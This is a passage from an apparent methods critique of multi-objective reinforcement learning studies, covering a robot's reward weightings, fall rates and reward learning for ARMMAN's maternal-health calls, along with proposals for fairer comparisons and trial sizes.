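AETDICE's lead of 0.64 over equal weights is equivalent to adding 16 units, or roughly 5 per cent, to both totals in every run. Equal weights do poorly because they favour moving diagonally, while AETDICE's robot picks one direction in each run and varies it between runs.

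The comparison included only these three weightings, and the two extreme ones can be combined. Kim and colleagues also report the plain average of the two utilities for each policy, which lets us work out the utilities themselves. They are about (1087, 372) with all weight on the first direction and (89, 2355) with all weight on the second. Choosing between these two policies by a fair coin toss before each run would give average utilities of (588, 1364), for a score of about 13.59. Randomizing between two policies optimized for ordinary rewards would therefore achieve more than four fifths of AETDICE's gain. The curved objective is still needed to show that mixing is worthwhile and in what proportions.

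Another experiment used a two-legged robot whose utility increases with speed and decreases with effort. When the utility mainly emphasised saving effort, the robot fell in 21.3 per cent of runs. Kim and colleagues then added a third reward for keeping the torso high, with a penalty that grows steeply as the total of this reward drops towards a threshold. The robot then fell in 1.7 per cent of runs.

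That is a large improvement, but the researchers changed both what they measured and the curve they applied to it. They did not test a fixed-weight program with the same torso reward and a tuned weight. If that program had fallen just as rarely, the new measurement would explain the improvement.

### Could a better single reward do as well?

A sceptic can say that most of these gains came from something other than the objective, and that a designer with the same information could match them by changing the reward. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) describes one way to redesign rewards. Using records of 2,127 women in ARMMAN's programme, the method learned rewards from health experts' advice about who should receive calls. The learned rewards moved calls towards women at higher risk but reduced listening in other groups. Each woman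 still had a single reward, so the method changed priorities without a multi-attribute planner.

The reply is weaker when the best plan has to mix policies, because no fixed weights can single out the right mixture. It also leaves open how the designer would find the right reward. If finding it takes fifty attempts and a user who can recognise good behaviour, measuring a utility function might be quicker.

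A fair comparison would first fix how plans are scored, for example with a utility function drawn from interviews with the people affected. One team would plan for that function directly. The other would use ordinary rewards, with the same data, the same states (including any running totals), and the same time for tuning. It could reweight the attributes, add new ones, and mix policies where randomising is acceptable. Both teams would tune on one set of scenarios and be tested on another, with enough repeated training runs to separate the effect of a better objective from luck in training. The toxic-exposure roster shows why the repeated runs are needed.

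For ARMMAN, a trial could compare the index with a list of women who have stopped listening, ranked by next week's expected gain using the same predictions. It would need about 22,000 women in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a difference as large as the one between the index and enrolment order. The gap would probably be smaller against a method better than enrolment order, and halving it would quadruple the number of women required.

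The researchers could reduce that number by applying both rules to everyone and randomising calls only among the women selected by just one rule. Women selected by both rules, or by neither, provide no information about which rule is better. The researchers would then compare how many of the randomised women are still taking iron and calcium months later.
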